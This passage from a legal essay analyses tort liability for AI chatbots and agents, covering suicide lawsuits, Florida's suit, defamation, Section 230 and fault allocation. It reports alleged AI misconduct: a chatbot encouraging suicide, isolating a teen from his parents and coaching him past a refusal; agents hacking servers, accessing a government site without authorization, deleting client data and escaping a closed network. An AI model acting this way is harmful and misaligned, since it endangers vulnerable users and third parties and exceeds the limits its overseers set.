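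The case never reached trial because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and several similar lawsuits. Fortune (2026) reports that the filings disclosed no terms and no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or show good cause to reopen the case. The ruling therefore remains one trial judge's view of untested allegations. Other courts may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it.

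### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from confiding in them.

The Raines' main evidence is the record of Adam's conversations with ChatGPT. By their count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nobody intervened and the conversations continued. If those numbers are right, they are stronger evidence of foreseeability and breach than of causation, because they suggest that the company's software had detected the danger. According to Bloomberg Government's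 *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the Raines also allege that a safer design was possible, because OpenAI could already block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way.

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied causing the death. It said ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used the chatbot. It also accused him of breaking its terms of use, which require parental consent for minors and prohibit users from getting around safeguards. The Raines allege that ChatGPT itself showed him how to get around a refusal.

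Much of what the two sides say is compatible. Both quote from the same logs, and the same chatbot can refer a boy to a helpline in one message and harm him in another. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This makes it harder for the company to call such a failure unforeseeable, though it doesn't establish that the failure caused Adam's death.

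No court has yet ruled on those arguments. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the case with other suits over ChatGPT and paused them. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) puts the number at twelve, although press counts vary. In the latest reported step, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers in August 2026 to lead the claimants' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three further suits in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

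In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the claimant alleges that ChatGPT fed a mentally ill man's delusions before he turned violent. The judge decided only that the federal case need not wait for a similar one in state court. Courthouse News reported the decision under the headline *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, which can make a procedural ruling look like a victory for the claimant.

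### Did the chatbot cause the death?

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own deliberate act, which breaks the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the death. One exception is *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which a California appeals court held that a defendant can be liable for carelessly causing a mental condition that leaves the victim unable to control an impulse to suicide. A hospital or jail may also have a duty to protect someone in its care. But in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to impose such a duty on church counselors, even though they knew the young man they were advising was suicidal.

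OpenAI can compare ChatGPT to the counselors, who talked to a troubled person but had no control over him. The families can answer that they do not need to show a special relationship, because a manufacturer owes its users a duty to make a reasonably safe product. They can add that suicide is the danger a self-harm safeguard is meant to prevent. That makes it difficult to dismiss the death as an unforeseeable event that broke the chain of causation, but it does not show whether the person would otherwise have lived.

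As in the mailbox example, how hard that is to prove depends on the alleged failing:

| Alleged failing | What the family must show | What the developer can answer |
|---|---|---|
| The app did not check users' ages | A check would have kept the child out | The child could have lied or used another chatbot |
| The chatbot continued after signs of danger | Stopping, or alerting someone, would have prevented the death | It had already recommended help, without success |
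| The chatbot supplied dangerous information | The person would not otherwise have had it in time | The same information was available elsewhere |
| The chatbot discouraged the person from confiding in family | The person would have spoken up and relatives would have acted | The person had already decided to hide it |

The last of these is probably the strongest where the logs support it, because it rests on a particular person who would have tried to help, and parents can testify to what they would have done. Research also suggests that an interruption can save a life. The psychologist Richard Seiden followed up 515 people who had been physically prevented from killing themselves at one California site, and reported in 1978 that about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. Those people may have differed from someone who planned a suicide alone over several months, so the figure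 makes a family's argument plausible but does not prove it.

Conversation logs can establish what a user disclosed, what the chatbot replied, how long the conversation lasted and whether a safeguard operated. Few other suicide cases have such a detailed record of the victim's last weeks. But logs omit whatever happened at school, at home or on another app, and they cannot show how a reader understood an ambiguous line. The character's invitation to "come home" did not mention death. Sewell may have read it as encouragement, or he may have made up his mind before he wrote the question.

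Plaintiffs also choose which messages to quote in a complaint. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) opens with "Trying Again Together", the title that GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, allegedly gave to a user's chats about suicide. It alleges that the model's last words to her were "I'm with you." Both phrases are disturbing in that setting, but a court would still need the surrounding messages to judge whether the chatbot was supporting the woman or her plan to kill herself. The defense will surely quote the chatbot's most cautious replies.

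Even a complete chat log does not rule out reverse causation. People whose depression is worsening may use a chatbot more often and write to it more bleakly, so the log would show both changes before a death whether or not the chatbot contributed.

OpenAI's usage figures have the same limitation. In October 2025 the company estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI therefore deals with suicidal users constantly and could not plausibly call them a surprise, but the estimate doesn't measure how many were suicidal because of ChatGPT. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at that rate, there would be about 72,000 deaths a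 year, or 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect.

Better statistics could reveal an effect, for example by comparing similar users who received a new model at different times, but they might not be enough to prove an individual case. Suppose a chatbot raised the number of suicides in a group from 100 to 120. It would have caused 20 deaths, but the chance that it caused any particular one of the 120 would be only one in six, well short of "more likely than not". A chatbot could therefore kill many people without any family being able to prove its case from statistics alone. The logs are very important because they may contain evidence that one death was much more likely than average to have been among the 20.

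### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

A state can avoid part of this problem because some of its claims do not depend on any particular death. On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in a state court in Highlands County. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that they are to blame for suicides, mass shootings, addiction among minors and a loss of critical thinking. Uthmeier also seeks to hold Altman personally liable.

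Rinkerman lists the ten counts. Four allege unfair, unconscionable or deceptive practices under Florida's consumer protection statute. Two allege negligence and gross negligence. Two claim strict product liability, one for the design and one for missing warnings. The ninth alleges fraudulent misrepresentation by OpenAI but not Altman, and the tenth alleges a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares.

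For the deceptive-practices count, the state must mainly show that OpenAI's marketing was likely to mislead reasonable consumers. For instance, it alleges that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and that several advertisements never mentioned that its answers could be wrong. Advertisements are easy to present in court, and the state doesn't have to reconstruct a dead person's state of mind. The negligence and product claims will be harder because the state has to connect OpenAI's conduct to actual injuries. The nuisance count raises the practical problem of how anyone would abate the nuisance, which Rinkerman calls potentially "mindboggling".

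Florida's suit against OpenAI has moved between courts without a decision on its merits. OpenAI took it to federal court in July, arguing that it raised questions of federal law, partly because the state relies on violations of a federal children's privacy statute. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The judge held that using a federal violation to support a state consumer claim did not give the federal court jurisdiction, and that federal law had not completely displaced the state claims.

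On September 28 Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, report that his motion cites the Hugging Face attack, attempted hacks of US government websites, an OpenAI agent's unauthorized access to an Australian health department site, and the risks to children. OpenAI's spokesman said in response that the company wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". There is no public report of a ruling on the motion.

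The motion combines two different kinds of evidence. An agent's attack on a company's servers during a test is evidence about OpenAI's control of its most capable models, but very weak evidence about how ChatGPT talks to a lonely teenager. A temporary injunction normally requires a likelihood of success and a threat of harm that money cannot repair. The claims about children fit those requirements better than the hacking incidents do, but they support a narrower order, such as one requiring effective age checks, more than they support a halt to development.

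### A false accusation that caused no loss

*Walters v. OpenAI* went further than the death cases because the judge ruled on evidence, not just allegations. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, and it falsely told him that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the group. Riehl had the real documents, soon established that the accusation was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in a Georgia state court.

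In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT had displayed a warning that it could not open the document he linked to, and OpenAI warned users generally about errors. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, let alone that it knew of the falsehood or recklessly disregarded the truth. The court declined to treat releasing a model that sometimes makes mistakes as negligent in itself. Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual loss, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a claimant can seek punitive damages.

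A disclaimer will not necessarily protect a developer. Riehl was a skeptical professional with the source documents in front of him. If he had believed the accusation and an employer had then dropped Walters, the case would have been very different. A general warning also does little for the person defamed, who never sees the warning and cannot check the answer. In the death cases, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes is an even weaker defense, because the families are not mainly complaining about factual errors.

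In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg issued a temporary injunction against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, over a false statement that taxpayers fund the campaign group Campact. Unlike *Walters*, the decision went against the developer, but the contrast is only partial because German law allows a court to stop a false statement without proof of fault or financial loss. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, may provide an American test of damages. It sued Google in 2025, alleging that customers canceled contracts after an AI-generated search summary falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. If it can prove those cancellations, it will have the evidence of loss that Walters lacked.

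### The free speech defense

Developers argue that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. Character Technologies relied on earlier cases in which families blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and the game Dungeons & Dragons. Its lawyers said the medium made no difference.

Garcia replied that speech requires a speaker who intends to convey something, and that a language model has no intentions in the human sense. Character Technologies answered that courts look for intent only when deciding whether conduct, such as burning a flag, counts as expression, and that words are speech without that test. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* describes both positions. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free speech organization FIRE, objects that Judge Conway started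 by presuming that the output was not expressive and ignored some of the people whose rights were at stake. It warns that early rulings on a new medium can become defaults for decades. The law professor Goldman also harshly criticizes her reasoning in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*.

The critics have a point that chatbot output deserves some protection as speech. Users read chatbots' answers for ideas and information, and they would lose something of value if a state banned chatbots from criticizing its governor. But the families do not need to show that the output has no protection. People can be liable for words that defraud or defame, and in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a claim against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. A chatbot's answer also differs from a song, which reaches everyone in the same form, because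 the chatbot may be answering one person who has just disclosed a plan to die. Claims about age checks or missing warnings restrict speech less, because they leave most of what the chatbot writes unchanged.

OpenAI now makes a related argument about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. The family of one victim, Tiru Chabba, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions and gave him information about weapons and the busiest times on campus. OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI also argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product.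 Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a widow's reply that the First Amendment cannot shield the company's conduct.

OpenAI's defense is stronger here than in *Raine* if ChatGPT only gave the gunman information he could have found in a library. It is much weaker if the logs show that he revealed his intentions and the chatbot encouraged him.

### Section 230

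Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, protects online services from liability for what other people post. Under the statute, a service is not treated as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". If a user defames a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can generally sue the user but not Facebook. OpenAI invoked Section 230 in its answer to the Raines' complaint, while Character Technologies based its motion to dismiss *Garcia* on free speech and state law.

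Chabba's family answered this defense before OpenAI raised it. According to Rinkerman, their complaint argues that OpenAI is itself a content provider, because the statute's definition includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. ChatGPT composes its answers and does not just store or display other people's. A developer can respond that the model learned from other people's text and reacts to the user's prompts. That argument might work when a chatbot reproduces a passage from a website, but it is much less convincing when the chatbot invents an embezzlement or tells a boy whom to confide in, since no other person provided that information.

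Claimants also argue that they are suing over a product's design, not published content. This argument has had some success against social media companies, which have a stronger claim to immunity than chatbot companies because their users write the posts. In the *Minute Order* (2026) in a Los Angeles case, Judge Carolyn Kuhl again rejected Meta's argument that Section 230 barred a young user's claims. But Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* points out that defendants who lose on immunity can still contest duty, injury and causation. In *De Leon v. DraftKings*, for example, a federal court dismissed claims about an addictive gambling app because New York product liability law required a physical injury. Families suing over a death would meet that requirement, but many users who allege only dependence or distress would not.

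The two defenses are also in tension. To claim its own free speech rights, a developer has to argue that the output is its expression, but to use Section 230 it has to argue that the same output is someone else's information. American procedure allows defendants to argue inconsistent positions in the alternative, and a developer can avoid some of the tension by relying on its users' right to read. Neither defense would help the developer of the mailbox agent much, because permanently deleting a client's scans is neither expression nor publication.

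## How do courts and juries divide fault between maker, deployer and user?

In the mailbox case, the developer, the studio and the office manager may all have been careless. Few courts have had to divide fault for harm done by a language model. The best guides so far are a small claim over an airline's chatbot, a jury verdict over a car's driver-assistance system, and a discrimination suit, not yet at trial, over hiring software.

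### An airline and its chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already flown could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but it linked to a page that ruled out applying after travel. Moffatt booked two last-minute flights and applied on time, but the airline refused the discount.

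In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

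The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless and misleading statement that harms someone who reasonably relies on it. Rivers based the duty of care on the relationship between a company and its customer. That relationship also explains why Moffatt could recover a purely financial loss, which strangers usually cannot do in negligence. Air Canada pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its site. Rivers saw no reason for a customer to trust one part of the site more than another, and he did not reduce the award because the correct policy was available. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

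Small-claims decisions do not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended this claim badly. It relied on contract terms without producing them and did not say what kind of chatbot it used, so Rivers found the airline careless without examining how it had tested the chatbot. His main point still seems right, and it supports Dickinson's view that old legal rules can deal with new machines. But the decision covers only the deployer and its customer, so Rivers did not have to decide whether any outside firm that built the chatbot should share the cost.

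### A distracted driver and the maker of Autopilot

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system. When he dropped his phone and bent to look for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Their car was parked off the road.

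In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault and the driver, McGee, 67% at fault. Hoodline (2026) reports that the jury set compensatory damages at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla owed 33% of the compensatory damages, about $43 million, and all of the punitive damages, for a total judgment of $243 million. McGee was not a defendant, so the judgment does not cover his share, about $86 million. Tesla refused to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Fortune (2025).

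The claimants said Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads like that one, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. Tesla (2025) replied in a post-trial motion that McGee alone caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla also said no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the accident.

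Judge Beth Bloom had already held that McGee's carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). Her opinion mentions a 2016 video in which Tesla said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" (Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*). A company that encourages people to rely on its system will have trouble putting all the blame on a user who does. But an earlier jury cleared Tesla in a case where the driver had been drinking.

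In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Tesla appealed. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, argues that companies will stop offering new safety features if juries punish them for not adding even more. It warns that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for objects that aren't there and be hit from behind. This is a serious objection to one of the three proposed features, but it is harder to see how the camera would have made the car less safe.

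Three state attorneys general have also sided with Tesla, according to the Chinese news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (凤凰网, 2026). They want the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the compensatory award, the total would fall to about $170 million. One of the three, James Uthmeier of Florida, is also suing OpenAI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending on its case page, last updated July 9, 2026.

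### Dividing a loss of $1 million

Under comparative fault, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and the claimant's own percentage reduces the award. Suppose the studio's agent deletes the archive of a larger client, which loses $1 million. The jury puts 60% of the fault on the studio for giving the agent unrestricted deletion rights, 30% on the developer for leaving out an undo function, and 10% on the client for keeping no copy. The client can recover $900,000.

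States differ on who must pay that sum. Under several liability, also called proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share, so the studio owes $600,000 and the developer $300,000. Under joint and several liability, the client can collect the whole $900,000 from either. If the developer pays the full amount, it can try to recover $600,000 from the studio.

The client will hardly notice the difference if both companies have money. If the studio goes bankrupt, however, the choice of rule matters a great deal:

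| Rule | What the developer pays | What the client loses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Several liability | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several liability only for a defendant at least 51% at fault | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| Several liability, with the bankrupt party's share divided among the others | $750,000 | $250,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $1,000,000 |

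In the fourth row, the developer and the client split the studio's missing $600,000 three to one, in proportion to their own fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1983 California case that used this method. After one party became insolvent, the court raised the remaining shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. Contributory negligence, which Maryland still uses, bars a claimant who is even slightly at fault from recovering damages. A common compromise bars only claimants whose share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%.

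Joint and several liability protects the victim, but it can be harsh on a defendant with money. A developer that was 1% at fault could end up paying for a bankrupt deployer's much worse mistakes. Several liability puts the risk of the deployer's bankruptcy on the victim, who is usually less able to bear it and had no say in which company the developer sold to.

Under vicarious liability, the office manager's share would normally count as the studio's. Adding an employee's share can push a company over the threshold for joint and several liability. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total made the employer jointly and severally liable because it exceeded the state's 60% threshold.

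### A software vendor as its customers' agent

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the difference between selling software and making decisions with it. Derek Mobley and other job applicants allege that Workday's screening tools discriminated against them. They sued Workday, not the employers that used the tools. The case was brought under discrimination law, so its rulings do not apply directly to tort claims, but they show how a court may treat a vendor whose product does part of its customers' work.

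The court allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' "agent", in the ordinary legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. According to the law firm Akin, the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The degree of automation mattered a great deal to this conclusion. A vendor whose software only stores applications would be much harder to call an agent than one whose software rejects candidates.

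In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable under California law only if its customers were. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she reasoned that an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity. If she is right, a vendor can be liable even if the applicants have proved nothing against the employers.

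The age claims have grown the most. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that a May 2025 ruling let Mobley notify other applicants and invite them to join. HR Dive reports that in March 2026 the court held that applicants can challenge screening that disadvantages older people even if nobody intended it to. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026) reports that a judge held in June that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, and that Judge Lin refused in July to let the company appeal immediately. The privilege ruling could hurt the applicants badly, because the tests may be the most direct evidence of how the tools treat different groups.

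In the latest step, on November 10, 2026, Workday opposed the applicants' request to sue as a class and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three disputed features and that each customer switches them on and configures them. If so, many individual results may depend on choices by employers who are not in the lawsuit.

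Colorado has passed a law that applies from January 2027 to some discrimination cases over automated decisions. It requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame.

### What mock jurors do with the machine's share

None of these rules lets a jury assign fault to the AI system, although some jurors may think it deserves some. Nguyen and colleagues tested where that blame goes in a November 2026 experiment with 199 Americans recruited online. Each participant judged two of four stories, which involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data.

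Participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. The researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person and asked them to divide fault again without it. In the final phase, participants learned how the law turns percentages of fault into money and could revise their answers while a calculator showed the effect.

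About 36% of the participants blamed the AI system in at least one story. They did so most often in the manuscript and data-loss stories, in which the company had also contributed to the harm. Three people who started with identical answers to the manuscript story show how differently jurors can handle the machine's share:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
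| One gave the machine's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One raised every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One shifted blame away from the company | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

With a loss of $1 million, the third person's change would cost the victim $150,000.

Nguyen and colleagues report that once the machine was off the form, some of its share went to the victim or the user in 73% of the answers that had blamed it. That figure is based on the assumption that the company should absorb the whole share, as an employer would for an employee, so it includes people who merely scaled up everyone's percentage. In 27% of answers, the victim or the user received more blame than proportional scaling would have given them. The lower figure is better evidence of a bias, but it may still be too high. Participants could see their earlier answers, so forgetting does not explain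 the changes. But no comparison group answered twice with the machine still on the form, so some of the changes may just have been second thoughts.

The researchers also tested whether jurors would adjust their percentages to avoid a legal cut-off. They taught two-thirds of the participants a rule with a cut-off, such as contributory negligence or a bar on claimants who are at least 50% at fault. Only 10 of 258 answers in that group moved across the relevant cut-off, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned rules without one. Nine of the ten moved in the victim's favor. One person lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same reasons as before. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, assuming that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, a promise the story did not mention. None of those who explained such a change mentioned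 the rule or the money.

No single rule had a statistically significant effect, although all four together raised victim-friendly outcomes by about 4 percentage points. The researchers conclude that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault so that a company has to pay, but the experiment is too small to give much confidence in that conclusion. For contributory negligence, only 14 of the 58 relevant answers began near the cut-off, so few people could easily have crossed it. For two of the other rules, the results are compatible with an effect of more than 12 points. A 2012 comparison of real verdicts by Best and Donohue is also evidence against the conclusion, because juries were less likely to put more than half the blame on the victim in states that bar claimants who are mostly at fault.

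Real jurors also hear witnesses and lawyers and argue with each other, while these participants read a short text alone. All of them had at least a bachelor's degree. The experiment treated the developer and the deployer as one company, so it cannot show how a jury would divide fault between them. The most useful result for the mailbox case may come from the data-loss story, in which the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups. Participants assigned him an average of 41% of the fault, not far below the point at which many states would award him no damages.

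### Shifting the loss by contract

Nguyen and colleagues left out the split between developer and deployer because they see it mainly as a matter of contract. Software subscription contracts commonly cap what the developer owes its customer, often at the fees paid over the previous year. Many also contain an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other.

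Suppose the studio accepted both terms and paid $5,000 in fees. If the client wins $300,000 from the developer and $600,000 from the studio, the developer can pass its $300,000 share to the studio, which then bears all $900,000. If the studio sues the developer over the studio's own losses, it may get no more than $5,000. Many American courts will not make a customer pay for the developer's own negligence unless the contract clearly says so, and they are reluctant to enforce such terms after gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.

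The client never agreed to any of this, so it is not bound by it. A contract can decide which company bears the loss, but it normally cannot take away an outsider's right to sue. Benavides and Angulo had accepted no terms from Tesla. Moffatt was Air Canada's customer, so the airline's terms might have mattered if it had produced them. Similarly, the client's own contract with the studio may limit what the studio owes it, but the developer usually cannot rely on that limit unless the contract extends it to suppliers.

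An airline or a large employer can negotiate over these terms, while a small studio usually has to accept them or find another product. The studio can reasonably carry the risks it controls, such as permissions and backups. But it cannot add a missing undo function or retrain a flawed model, and an indemnity that covers those defects gives the developer less reason to fix them. The indemnity is also worth little if the studio is bankrupt, and in a state with joint and several liability the developer may then have to pay the full $900,000 itself.

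## When does a recorded failure create a duty to prevent the next one?

A jury that divides fault compares what each party did with what it should have done, which often depends on what the party knew. A developer that has twice seen its agent delete the wrong files is in a much worse position than one that has never seen it happen. The recorded failures change what the first developer's duty of care requires, but they don't create a new duty, because the developer already owed one to everyone it foreseeably put at risk.

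Crimes by other people are an exception, since earlier incidents can determine whether any duty exists. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), the California Supreme Court held that a shopping center had no duty to hire security guards because it had no notice of similar violent crimes there. An AI developer that is sued over a shooting could rely on cases like this, and the victims' families would then look for earlier attacks in which the attacker had used a chatbot.

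### Notice and similar incidents

A defendant had notice of a danger if it knew or should have known of it. Earlier accidents are a standard way to prove notice. In *Simon v. Town of Kennebunkport* (1980), a woman broke her hip on an uneven sidewalk. Maine's highest court held that the jury should have heard testimony that as many as a hundred people had stumbled or fallen there in two years.

The earlier incidents must be substantially similar to the one in dispute. Courts apply this rule strictly when a claimant uses them to prove that a product is defective, and more loosely when the claimant uses them only to prove notice. If another company's agent wiped a drive while clearing a cache, the mailbox agent's developer had reason to check its own deletion tool, but that incident doesn't show that the mailbox agent had the same fault.

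Developers can nearly always point to some difference between the system that failed and the current one, because they replace their models every few months. The cause of the failure should matter more than the version number. If the old agent lost files because its deletion tool had no undo function, and the new agent uses the same tool, the change of model is almost irrelevant. The earlier incident is much weaker evidence if the old agent misread instructions in a way that retraining has since corrected.

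A general database entry is weak evidence under these rules, because it usually concerns somebody else's product and seldom establishes the cause. It is also hearsay if the publisher uses it to prove that the earlier deletion happened, but not if the publisher uses it only to show that a warning was in circulation. The developer cannot easily excuse itself by saying it never read the entry. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, a standard that a design studio would not have to meet.

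The developer's own test report is much stronger evidence. It is dated, concerns the same product, and records the test conditions. The hearsay rule does not exclude it, because a party's own statements are admissible against that party. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Ford Pinto fire, partly because Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness of the fuel system. Internal records also mattered in a recent case against Meta. According to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence*, a New Mexico jury saw employee warnings that the company had disregarded. The case ended in March 2026 with $375 million in civil penalties for misleading consumers and endangering children.

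Notice also has to come early enough for the defendant to act. If the developer received its first complaint an hour before the agent deleted the publisher's scans, it could hardly have redesigned the product in time, though it might have been able to switch off the deletion tool. A developer that runs the agent on its own servers can switch off the tool for every customer at once, which is a good reason to expect it to respond faster than a carmaker.

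### The Hand formula

Once a company knows of a danger, it still has to decide which precautions are worth taking. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which an unattended barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is due when its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

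B < P × L

Suppose the mailbox agent has 10,000 customers and each wrongful deletion costs somebody $500,000. A confirmation step would cost the developer $200,000 a year. The developer first estimates the risk at 1 in 100,000 per customer per year, then raises the estimate to 1 in 5,000 after a series of failures.

| Yearly risk per customer | Expected deletions a year | Expected loss a year | Is the step due? |
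|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | $50,000 | No |
| 1 in 25,000 | 0.4 | $200,000 | Break-even |
| 1 in 5,000 | 2 | $1,000,000 | Yes |

The product and the cost of the step are the same under both estimates, but the developer could reasonably leave the step out only under the first.

A few incidents can justify such a revision. If the yearly risk were 1 in 100,000, the chance of two or more deletions in a year among 10,000 customers would be about 1 in 200, so two deletions would be strong evidence that the first estimate was too low. The new estimate would be imprecise, because two deletions are compatible with a yearly risk anywhere from about 1 in 41,000 to 1 in 1,400. At the low end of that range, the step would still cost more than it saved.

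The developer can also dispute the other numbers. The confirmation step may not prevent every deletion, since Ash, the agent in the red-team study, asked the wrong person to confirm, and busy people click "yes" without reading. If the step prevented only half of the deletions, it would save $500,000 a year, which still exceeds its cost. The burden should also include customers' time. If each customer spent an hour a year on confirmations, at $40 an hour, the burden would rise to $600,000. The step would still be worthwhile with either change alone, but with both it would cost $600,000 a year to save $500,000. A recoverable folder might then be the better precaution, because it interrupts nobody.

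Failure rates from red-team studies can't be used directly in the Hand formula because they come from deliberate attacks. For rare disasters, there may be no usable figure. Suppose an escaped agent could cause $10 billion in damage, and experts put the yearly probability anywhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is between $10,000 and $10 million a year, so the formula can't determine whether a $1 million precaution is required. Hand conceded in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that the likelihood and size of a harm are hard to measure. Judges usually just tell juries to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done.

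A court can still ask how much it would have cost to learn more about the risk. If a $50,000 test would have shown which end of the range was right, a company that skipped it may have been careless, even though nobody can say how large the risk was. Similarly, an engineer who sees an agent reach the internet through a supposedly closed network can tell that somebody should investigate, even without estimating the probability of harm.

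### California v. OpenAI

*California v. OpenAI* is a prominent test of these ideas. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the case in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and other failures of control.

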